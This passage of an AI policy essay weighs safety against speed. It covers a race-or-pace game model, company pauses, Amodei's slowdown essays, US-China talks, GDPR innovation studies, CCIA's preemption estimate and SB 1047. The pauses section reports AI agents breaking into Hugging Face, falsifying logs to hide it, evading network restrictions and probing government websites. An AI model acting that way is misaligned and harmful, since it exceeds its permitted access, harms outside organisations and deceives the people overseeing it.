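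The burden of the safeguards may have shrunk partly because Anthropic had committed itself to bearing it. Its safety policy allowed it to release more dangerous models only with adequate safeguards, so it could reduce the burden only by making the safeguards themselves less burdensome. In the copyright dispute, OpenAI treated performance as fixed and permission as what it had to sacrifice, so its engineers had much less reason to find out how good a model they could build with permission.

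Some safeguards may remain burdensome. A company can't speed up six months of testing by reusing calculations. A safeguard with a low average burden can also affect a few people heavily. Most people never ask Claude about toxic chemicals, so a large share of those five refusals may fall on chemists and doctors who have good reasons to ask.

### The best defence of the companies

Companies can reply, like the defenders of public-input exercises, that somebody has to decide under current constraints. Teenagers were using ChatGPT every day in September 2025, and waiting for a perfect way to identify them would have left the old rules in place. Companies often add that their rivals would go ahead anyway, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

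They can also say that admitting a conflict is more honest than denying it. Nobody could object to the college assistant's trade-off, because the company never disclosed it. Altman made his ranking of values public, so a parent or a privacy campaigner can criticize it. If critics treat every such admission as an excuse, companies will stop making them.

This is a good argument for publishing, and it counts in favour of both Altman's post and Anthropic's figures. It supports the copyright submission less strongly, because there OpenAI acknowledged a conflict but described the alternatives so narrowly that its own position looked like the only sensible one. A company can be candid about a conflict but not about the options it rejected. Altman writes that OpenAI made its decisions "after talking with experts", but he doesn't say what the experts disagreed about or which other policies they considered.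 The need to decide quickly, as with a chatbot's default answers, justifies only a provisional policy.

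## The claim that no single company or country can afford to slow down

When a company says that its rivals would go ahead anyway, it is claiming that competition makes the conflict between safety and speed unavoidable. Governments make the same claim about other governments. On this view, a developer can't both take the time to make its AI safe and keep its place in the race while others keep racing.

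The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model of this situation in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two AI companies each decide whether to race or to pace, which means slowing down enough for safety work to keep up. Each cell shows company 1's payoff, then company 2's, and higher numbers are better.

| | Company 2 paces | Company 2 races |
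|---|---|---|
| Company 1 paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Company 1 races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company 2 slows down, company 1 gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If company 2 races, company 1 gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. The same payoffs apply to company 2, so racing is better for each company whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

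If the table describes the situation, a chief executive who says "we can't afford to slow down alone" is right. But that doesn't mean nobody can slow down. Suppose a regulator imposes a 1.5-point fine on any company that races. Racing now yields 2.5 points against a rival that paces and 0.5 against one that races, while pacing still yields 3 and 1, so both companies pace. The conflict is a practical dilemma that an enforceable agreement could remove.

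The regulator also has to catch the companies that race. If it catches only half of them, the average fine falls to 0.75 points and racing becomes the better choice again, so the fine would have to exceed two points. Companies that face the same choice with every new model might manage without a regulator, because each can threaten to race from then on if the other breaks the agreement. A company that cheats gains one point now and loses one point in every later round, which leaves it worse off unless it values each round less than half as much as the one before. But the threat doesn't work if nobody can detect cheating, or if racing once would win a permanent lead.

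### What the table leaves out

The payoffs are assumptions. A 4 for racing alone means that winning is the best outcome even for a company that cut corners on safety to do it. A company that fears losing control of its own system might value that win at only 2.5. Each company would then do best by matching its rival, so it would pace without the threat of penalties if it were confident that the other would too. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may therefore also disagree about whether an agreement needs penalties.

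The table has only two players, but a third company that ignores their agreement could overtake both. The table also leaves out payoffs for the public, who may suffer in an accident or wait longer for a useful product. Competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because they may be exploiting the public rather than protecting it.

A slowdown is harder to enforce between countries than between companies. A government can fine the companies in its territory, but no authority can fine both the United States and China. The two countries would have to monitor each other and rely on the threat of racing again. This is one reason to start domestically, as the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, instead of waiting for an international deal.

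### Conditional pledges and actual pauses

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for its most dangerous models. The new version let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly.

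Anthropic had made a firmer promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped it in February 2026. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, says the main change is that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else has already released such models. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor.

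Such exceptions make sense for a company that expects to be the only one slowing down. But they make its safeguards depend on those of its least careful competitor. If two companies have such exceptions, a reckless release by a third could lead both to loosen their rules, even if each would otherwise have kept them. The company that benefits from the exception also decides whether it applies.

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down anyway. In July, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide it, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, and later reported in *Path to Astra* that it had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose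 models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after further incidents in which its agents got past network restrictions or probed government websites, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training and using its most capable models with tools. It then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for October.

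These pauses refute the literal claim, because two leading companies stopped work that mattered to them without waiting for their rivals to agree. But both were responding to incidents. A company whose agents have just attacked outsiders risks lawsuits and lost customers if it carries on, so pausing may have been in its own interest whatever its rivals did. The pauses are weaker evidence about what a company will do when racing looks profitable and nothing has gone wrong yet. They also didn't bind anyone else. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

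### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, changed his public position during 2026. In January, his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read the essay as a commitment to racing on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called it essential for the US and its allies to stay ahead of China. In June, the company proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, adding that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could prove that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, that he didn't think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

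By September, Amodei (2026) was explicitly calling for a slowdown, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that this could outrun people's ability to control the results. He also feared that within six to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

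His plan has three steps, which roughly match what the two companies in the table lack. First, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees would check what each company does. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one it could take alone.

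Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected that laboratories could police themselves without a "cartel".

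The support is less informative than it looks because every player in the table prefers joint pacing to joint racing, and so gives up nothing by saying that everyone should slow down. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* makes the related point that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

Evaluators have made some progress on verification. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* concludes that laboratories have let evaluators in but have not given them the full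 access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. A rival would need stronger verification than this before relying on an agreement.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued for slowing down enough to develop it safely. Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not good enough by then. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him saying that no safety incident had caused the delay, and notes that smaller research projects continued.

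This is better evidence of voluntary restraint than the summer pauses. Amodei estimates that leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic controls almost all the evidence. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

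Investors who read that prospectus knew about the delay, and in November they still bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares, the largest public offering on record. A leading company could evidently slow one stage of its work for some weeks without driving investors away. They might have reacted differently to a year-long delay.

### Whether worried companies could slow down by themselves

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, responded to the September essay by arguing that if OpenAI and Anthropic think progress is too fast, they can slow down without asking Washington to force their competitors to do the same. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, summarises his response as "Slow *yourselves* down". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, agreed that the companies don't need Congress to slow down.

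A company can consistently race while asking for a law against racing. In the table, a company does best by racing if there is no law, but it would be better off if a law made every company slow down. A company that slows down alone also can't protect the public from its rivals' agents. Amodei replies that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

But Sacks is right that a company can do something alone, and the pauses support him. He could fairly ask how much more these companies could do. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wants the law to require about 60 to 90 days. A company worried about its rivals would accept a short wait alone and one four to six times as long if every company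 had to wait, but a company that wanted credit for a small gesture might do the same.

Trump's allies in the technology industry suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. Tech Trenches adds that a company with $81 billion from a share sale could pay for government testing and embedded evaluators much more easily than one trying to catch up. The blog also contrasts the November essay with a weaker draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress.

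Whether the rules would protect incumbents depends on their design. Testing and evaluators cost about the same for a rich company as for a poor one, which favours the rich one. A waiting period may do the opposite, because it delays whichever company has just built a much better model and gives its followers time to catch up. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker accused Anthropic of wanting competitors to wait while it caught up. Lawmakers could reduce the advantage to incumbents by exempting companies far behind the frontier, as Amodei proposes, or by paying for the tests. A rule can both protect incumbents and make AI safer, so proof of a selfish motive wouldn't show that the risk is imaginary.

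Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objects to the plan, but because Anthropic was winning the race and he doesn't want the industry to police itself. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse and insists that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation can change companies' incentives. Le Pogam worries about the regulator rather than the industry, because Amodei says far more about controlling AI than about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Both are asking who would hold the power to slow AI, which the table doesn't cover.

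### Whether China would stop

Even a law that bound every American company would leave Chinese companies free to continue. In October 2026 the Republican congressman Brett Guthrie said that "China's not going to stop", and that a global pause would be hard to enforce and could leave the US behind. The Democrat Ted Lieu agreed that slowing down was not an option. But MeriTalk reports that both wanted federal safeguards, including a "kill switch" for dangerous systems, so even supporters of this argument against a general slowdown don't think it rules out every safety rule.

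In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri examines a more sweeping version of the argument, which he calls "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He identifies and rejects three assumptions behind this belief, namely that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

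Against the first, Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in 13 months. If rivals catch up within months, the benefit of racing alone is much smaller than the table's 4. But a narrow gap also makes a lead easier to lose. Amodei puts the US lead at six to 12 months, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up anywhere from about a sixth of it to half of it. The real loss would probably be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models, but it could add up if the wait applied to every generation. Abiri's figures are a good reason to doubt that winning would bring lasting safety, but they don't show that one side could slow down alone without losing much.

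His third objection is stronger. A country that removes safeguards to beat its adversary may end up with systems that its own developers can't control or that criminals can use to make biological weapons. Those dangers don't depend on who is ahead. He concludes that the only way to win is not to play, but he doesn't resolve what a country should do if its rival keeps playing. He may also be right that the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it suits companies and politicians, but China could still refuse to slow down.

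The US may have more room to slow down than a comparison of models suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the US has about ten times as much computing power as China. Amodei wants to keep that advantage by restricting chip exports, which would let American companies spend more time on safety without losing their lead. But export controls may also make an agreement harder to reach, because they could lead China to see calls to slow down as a trick. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

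After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House didn't say when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

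In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was under way and that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two leaders also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough and a worsening dispute over chips.

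In Shenzhen, Xi urged the US and China to coordinate on AI safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump told the same summit that the US opposed and would not allow any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Xi's appeal committed China to very little, and he may want coordination mainly because China is behind. But Trump was the one who openly refused that day, and an American politician who cites China's unwillingness as a fixed constraint should also mention Trump's. None of the terms announced so far limits how fast either country develops AI, so China has had no such promise to keep or break, and Guthrie's prediction remains untested.

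## Whether safety rules cost innovation, and how the argument is built

Politicians who say their country must not slow down usually assume that safety rules reduce innovation. This assumption combines four claims that each need different evidence, though these politicians tend to present it as one. Suppose a law requires companies that train large AI models to pay for an outside safety audit.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
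|---|---|
| The rule raises companies' costs | Bills, staff time and delays |
| Higher costs mean fewer or worse new products | A comparison with what would have happened without the rule |
| The public loses more from this than it gains in safety | Estimates of both the loss and the harm prevented |
| No cheaper rule would prevent as much harm | A search of the alternatives |

The claim that audits cost companies money is nearly always true, because auditors charge for their work. An opponent of the law can easily prove it and then talk as if it followed that the law will reduce innovation and should be dropped. But a company might pay for the audit out of its profits and launch the same products. Even if it cancels a product, the public may gain more from the faults the audit finds than it loses from the cancellation. And if a simpler audit would find the same faults, legislators can amend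 the law instead.

Weighing the loss against the harm is often the hardest part. Suppose the audits cost the public $100 million a year in lost products. If they cut the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident by one percentage point, they prevent an average of $200 million of harm a year, so the law is worth having. If they cut it by a tenth of a point, they prevent only $20 million, which is less than the loss. Nobody can measure such small changes in the chance of an accident that has never happened, so each side can choose a number that suits it.

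### Hirschman's three arguments and his warning to reformers

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) that opponents of reform had relied on the same three arguments for two centuries. The perversity argument is that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve, the futility argument that it will change nothing, and the jeopardy argument that it will endanger something valuable that people already have. All three are common in debates about AI. The claim that safety rules hold back innovation is a jeopardy argument, as is the claim that they will destroy America's technological lead. Opponents of the rules also use the perversity argument when they say the rules will drive developers to countries with no oversight, and the futility argument when they say companies will find ways round them.

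Any of these arguments may be true of a particular law. But people have made them against so many reforms, including some that turned out well, that they prove little without evidence about the law itself. They can also contradict each other, as when someone says both that companies will easily evade a law and that it will cripple them.

Hirschman also warned reformers about their own habit of assuming that all good things go together and that a new reform can't harm anything people already value. The usual reply to the jeopardy argument, that safety or innovation is a "false choice", may be an example. It is a claim that the conflict can be solved, so anyone who makes it should be able to point to an available option that serves both values.

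### Europe's missing apps

Much of the evidence people cite about technology laws and innovation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

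The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, so their loss mattered less than the fall in new apps. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, higher costs would mostly stop them from launching failures. But the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps, so the market lost successes as well as failures. Using a model of how people choose apps, the researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from the market.

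It is less clear whether GDPR caused all this. A good test would compare apps subject to the law with similar apps that weren't, but the law applies to any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever it is based. Of the apps whose developers were in the EU, 42.1% left within a year. For developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%, so either the law or something else affected developers everywhere.

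In a reply, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) suggest that Google was the cause, because it was clearing out old and low-quality apps at the time. Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps on one day in March, about two months before the law took effect. Apple's store had no comparable drop in its total.

Janßen and colleagues thought Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the departures. They also found that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely as other apps to leave within a quarter (29.7% against 15.6%), and that the apps that left had received few updates. They took both findings as signs that developers were avoiding the cost of compliance. But Google was removing outdated apps and those that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, so both patterns fit the Oxford explanation equally well.

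The finding about new apps is stronger. Separate data that Janßen and colleagues obtained for Apple's store also show new apps falling by about half, which a clean-up by Google can't explain. They also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in 11 said they had decided not to launch one they had already built. So GDPR probably prevented some new apps, though perhaps fewer than the headline figure suggests.

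This still doesn't show that the law did more harm than good. The share of new apps that asked for sensitive permissions fell from about 50% to 44%, though part of that drop continued an earlier trend. The researchers didn't estimate the value of the extra privacy, and they say policymakers can weigh the losses they found against other objectives. A politician who cites the missing apps as proof that the law was a mistake skips that comparison.

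### Investment and uncertainty

Studies of investment have a better comparison group. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared changes in venture capital in Europe and the United States, so a recession that hit both places equally would not affect the result. According to a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the US, and by about 31% for companies that relied more on data.

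The phrase "relative to the US" matters because deals that move from Europe to America widen the gap between them without reducing the total. If each had 100 deals a month and investors moved ten from Europe to America, Europe would have 90 and America 110. European deals would have fallen by 18% relative to American ones, but by only 10% in absolute terms, and the total would be the same. European governments might still care about those ten deals, but the loss would be to Europe rather than to innovation as a whole.

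There is some evidence that investors did move. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6%. Deals by European investors fell by 13%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Americans also became more likely to join deals led by Europeans, which offset part of the loss. This pattern suggests that the law made it harder for distant investors to judge a company, perhaps because nobody yet knew what would count as compliance. Courts hadn't tested the rules, and many large platforms announced their approach only around the day the law took effect.

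In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) argue that uncertainty about regulation does more damage than regulation itself. They find the evidence on GDPR mixed. For example, some companies turned from radically new products to small improvements, but demand for privacy technology grew. The evidence on uncertainty is more consistent across industries. In medical technology, the first company to bring a new kind of device to American regulators waits about a third longer for approval than those that follow, and the delay shrinks when regulators publish clear guidance.

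If they are right, legislators could make a safety rule hold back innovation less, without weakening it, by writing it clearly and not changing it. A government that keeps trying to overturn AI laws also creates uncertainty, even if it is trying to help innovation. But a clear and stable rule can still do a lot of harm to innovation. A permanent ban on training new models would be clear, and it would stop far more innovation than a vague duty to publish a safety policy.

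### Bradford's "false choice"

The law professor Anu Bradford makes the best-known case against blaming Europe's rules for its weak technology industry. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that deeper features of the American economy explain the gap. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* summarises the four she thinks Europe lacks:

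- a single digital market, instead of national laws and cultures that divide customers
- plentiful venture capital, where European start-ups depend on more cautious banks
- forgiving bankruptcy laws and a culture that accepts risk
- immigration policies that attract skilled foreigners

This is a persuasive explanation of the gap. Google, Amazon and Facebook all became giants before GDPR took effect, so that law can't be why they are American. But the investment studies compare deals just before and after GDPR took effect in May 2018. Europe's banks and bankruptcy laws changed little over those months, so they can't easily explain a sudden fall in deals. Rules may have left Europe with fewer new companies, even if they have little to do with why it is behind.

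Suppose Europe produces 100 successful technology companies a decade and would produce 110 without its digital rules. Better capital markets and easier immigration might raise those numbers to 200 with the rules and 220 without them. Bradford would be right that the other reforms matter much more. But Europeans would still have to decide whether the rules were worth losing 20 companies, so the choice would not be false.

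Bradford accepts that rules sometimes impede innovation and denies only that the trade-off is inevitable. But she also argues that stronger privacy and speech protections in the US would not compromise innovation, because they wouldn't damage its capital markets or drive away foreign talent. That doesn't follow, since a rule can raise the cost of a product without affecting either. Her argument here comes close to the habit Hirschman warned reformers about.

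Her example of a rule that encouraged innovation has a similar weakness. After GDPR, Apple let iPhone users stop apps from tracking them but kept its own access to the data. This gave users more control, but some of Apple's gain came at the expense of other advertisers. Showing that the rule increased innovation overall would require counting what Apple's rivals lost as well.

### CCIA's $600 billion

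Some estimates of what regulation costs depend almost entirely on one assumption. In November 2025, Congress was considering a federal law that would override state AI laws, which is known as preemption. *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), claimed that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

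Most of the total, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue. CCIA calculates it in four steps:

1. Economists at the Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035.
2. CCIA applies this to projected output of about $44 trillion, which gives $660 billion in 2035.
3. The federal government usually collects 17.3% of output in taxes, so it gains $114 billion that year.
4. Adding smaller gains for 2026 to 2034 brings the total to $561 billion.

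The arithmetic is right, but the 1.5% doesn't measure the effect of preemption. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) compares an economy that has AI with one that doesn't. By crediting the whole difference to preemption, CCIA implies that AI would add nothing to the economy before 2036 if states kept their laws. CCIA argues that conflicting state laws would slow adoption "to a crawl", but it gives no evidence that they would stop it. Arnon's own very preliminary estimate is that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, which is less than CCIA expects from preemption alone.

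The other $39 billion is a saving on consultants, lawyers and other professional contractors, on whom CCIA expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion over the decade. CCIA assumes that AI makes its users 15% more productive and that preemption raises adoption by 20%, and multiplies the two to get a 3% saving. That calculation is correct only if 20 more workers in every 100 start using AI. If adoption rose from 40% of workers to 48%, also a 20% increase, the saving would be 1.2%, or about $16 billion.

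CCIA doesn't use this assumption in its tax estimate, which treats all of AI's contribution to the economy as the result of preemption. If preemption raised that contribution by a fifth, the extra revenue would be about $94 billion rather than $561 billion. Even $94 billion could be too high, because AI may shift income from wages to profits, which the government taxes differently. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that Yale researchers found federal revenue in 2030 would change little if AI raises growth only slowly.

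Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had estimated the benefit at up to $269 billion. Part of the increase was justified, because the earlier version counted the same $120 billion of extra output every year, whereas a boost to growth builds up over time. But both versions attribute all the growth from AI to preemption, and neither subtracts the harm that state laws might prevent.

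Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions rather than an independent estimate. The figure is still politically useful because CCIA suggested that Congress could use the money to send every adult citizen a $2,500 cheque. That makes a guess about how companies respond to state laws look like money Congress already has, and a legislator who wants to keep those laws has to explain why voters shouldn't receive it.

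### Thresholds and who pays

There are few estimates of the cost of laws aimed specifically at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites a projection that Colorado's AI law would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. But that law concerns discrimination by algorithms, so the projection is a poor guide to what a safety audit would cost a frontier developer.

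The effect of such a cost depends heavily on the company's size. Suppose a law requires audits, reports and staff that cost any company $2 million a year.

| Yearly revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $2 million | 0.4% |
| $5 million | $2 million | 40% |

The larger company would hardly notice, while the smaller one would probably close. There is some evidence that GDPR had a similar effect. Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite a study of 61 countries in which companies heavily exposed to European markets lost about 8% of their profits. The effect was larger for small technology firms, while big IT service providers had no significant decline.

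Legislators can avoid most of this problem by exempting small companies. A bill before Congress covers only developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. Someone who opposes such a law on behalf of start-ups is misdescribing it, unless the cost reaches them indirectly. Start-ups could face higher prices, but probably not by much. If the larger company passed on its full 0.4%, a start-up that spent $50,000 a year on its models would pay $200 more.

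Thresholds also have drawbacks. If the law applied from $500 million in revenue, a company that grew from $499 million to $501 million would spend all of the extra $2 million on compliance. Legislators could soften this by phasing the duties in. Deciding what to do about a small company with a dangerous model is harder. A high threshold spares more companies but misses more risks, so legislators still face the conflict between safety and innovation when they choose where to set it.

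### Narrow safeguards or permission by default

In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, Herbosch (2026) looks for a less burdensome kind of rule. He compares the EU's AI Act, which imposes many duties on developers, with an American proposal to suspend state regulation of AI, and argues that neither deals well with liability or discrimination, two existing areas of law. Modern AI systems are hard to predict or explain, so people harmed by them may struggle to prove what went wrong. Herbosch wants narrow procedural safeguards, such as good documentation and clear accountability, built on existing laws. A court could then examine a developer's test records, for instance, without the state telling developers how to build their systems.

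He calls this a Pareto principle for AI regulation, and claims that it would maximise safety while hindering innovation as little as possible. But it would still hinder innovation more than having no rule. Like designs P and Q, documentation and a full safety audit could both be on the Pareto frontier, with the audit hindering innovation more and preventing more harm. Herbosch's argument is mainly legal, and he would need measurements of both effects to show that documentation is the better choice. Given his proposal, people who oppose all regulation have to explain why even record-keeping would be too great a burden.

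Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, would start from the opposite default. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (Thierer, 2023), he contrasts the precautionary principle, under which developers must show that a product is safe before releasing it, with "permissionless innovation", under which they may release it unless it is shown to be harmful. His main evidence is American communications policy. For decades, regulators decided who could broadcast or run a telephone service, often to the benefit of established companies. He blames their rules for the failure of DuMont, a would-be national television network of the 1950s, and says viewers waited another 30 years for a fourth network. By contrast, Apple and Microsoft needed no licence to sell computers and software, and their industry flourished.

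This history supports the concern that regulators may be too cautious. People can see an accident that a rule failed to prevent, but not the network or app that a rule kept from existing, so nobody campaigns for the missing product. But the old communications rules often kept competitors out of a market altogether. Requiring a company to test its model and publish the results is much less restrictive, and the story of DuMont provides little evidence of how much that would hinder innovation.

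Thierer says policymakers must choose between the two defaults, but his own proposals fall between them. He accepts that AI needs some safeguards, and suggests industry standards, product recalls, consumer protection law and the courts. Most of these work best when a harm is small enough to compensate and someone can trace it to a company. A recall can't retrieve a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and a lawsuit can't fully compensate the victims of a disaster that bankrupts the defendant. His approach is therefore more convincing for a shopping assistant than for a system that could help someone make a biological weapon.

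### From privacy law to frontier AI

Thierer's worry about missing products fits the app market best. Anyone with a laptop could build an app, and because nobody knew which ones would succeed, fewer attempts meant fewer successes. Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and $2 million in compliance costs is unlikely to change how many try. GDPR also restricted the use of personal data to target advertisements, which many apps depended on for income. A duty to publish safety tests doesn't directly reduce what a developer can earn.

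Other findings apply better to AI. Investors, especially distant ones, may hesitate over a vague AI law as they did over a vague privacy law. Small companies that build on frontier models may have to wait to see how the large developers comply, as small companies did with the big platforms in 2018. These are reasons to make a law clear and give companies time to prepare.

The GDPR studies are least helpful for judging the rules that might burden frontier developers the most. A mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days, such as Amodei proposes, or a limit on model size would directly restrict what the leading companies can build and when. Privacy law has no close equivalent, so the studies can't show whether the burden of these measures would be slight or ruinous.

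The benefits of a frontier safety law are also harder to measure than those of GDPR. Researchers could count the apps that stopped asking for sensitive data within months of GDPR. A frontier safety law aims partly to prevent disasters that may never happen anyway, so after ten years its drawbacks could be all that anyone can observe, whether it had worked perfectly or been useless.

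## State bills on frontier AI

In August 2024, the California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), a bill to prevent disasters that AI had not yet caused. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He signed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. These bills had different requirements, so comparing them helps to separate conflicts caused by a bill's wording from those that better wording could not remove.

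### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also applied to fine-tuned (further trained) versions of these models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and cost more than $10 million. State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, wanted to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage.

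Before training such a model, a developer would have to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a protocol for testing and managing its dangers. The developer would have to assess the model before release, and could not release it if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

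If a violation harmed people or property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, the maximum penalties were about $10 million and $30 million.

### The objections and the text

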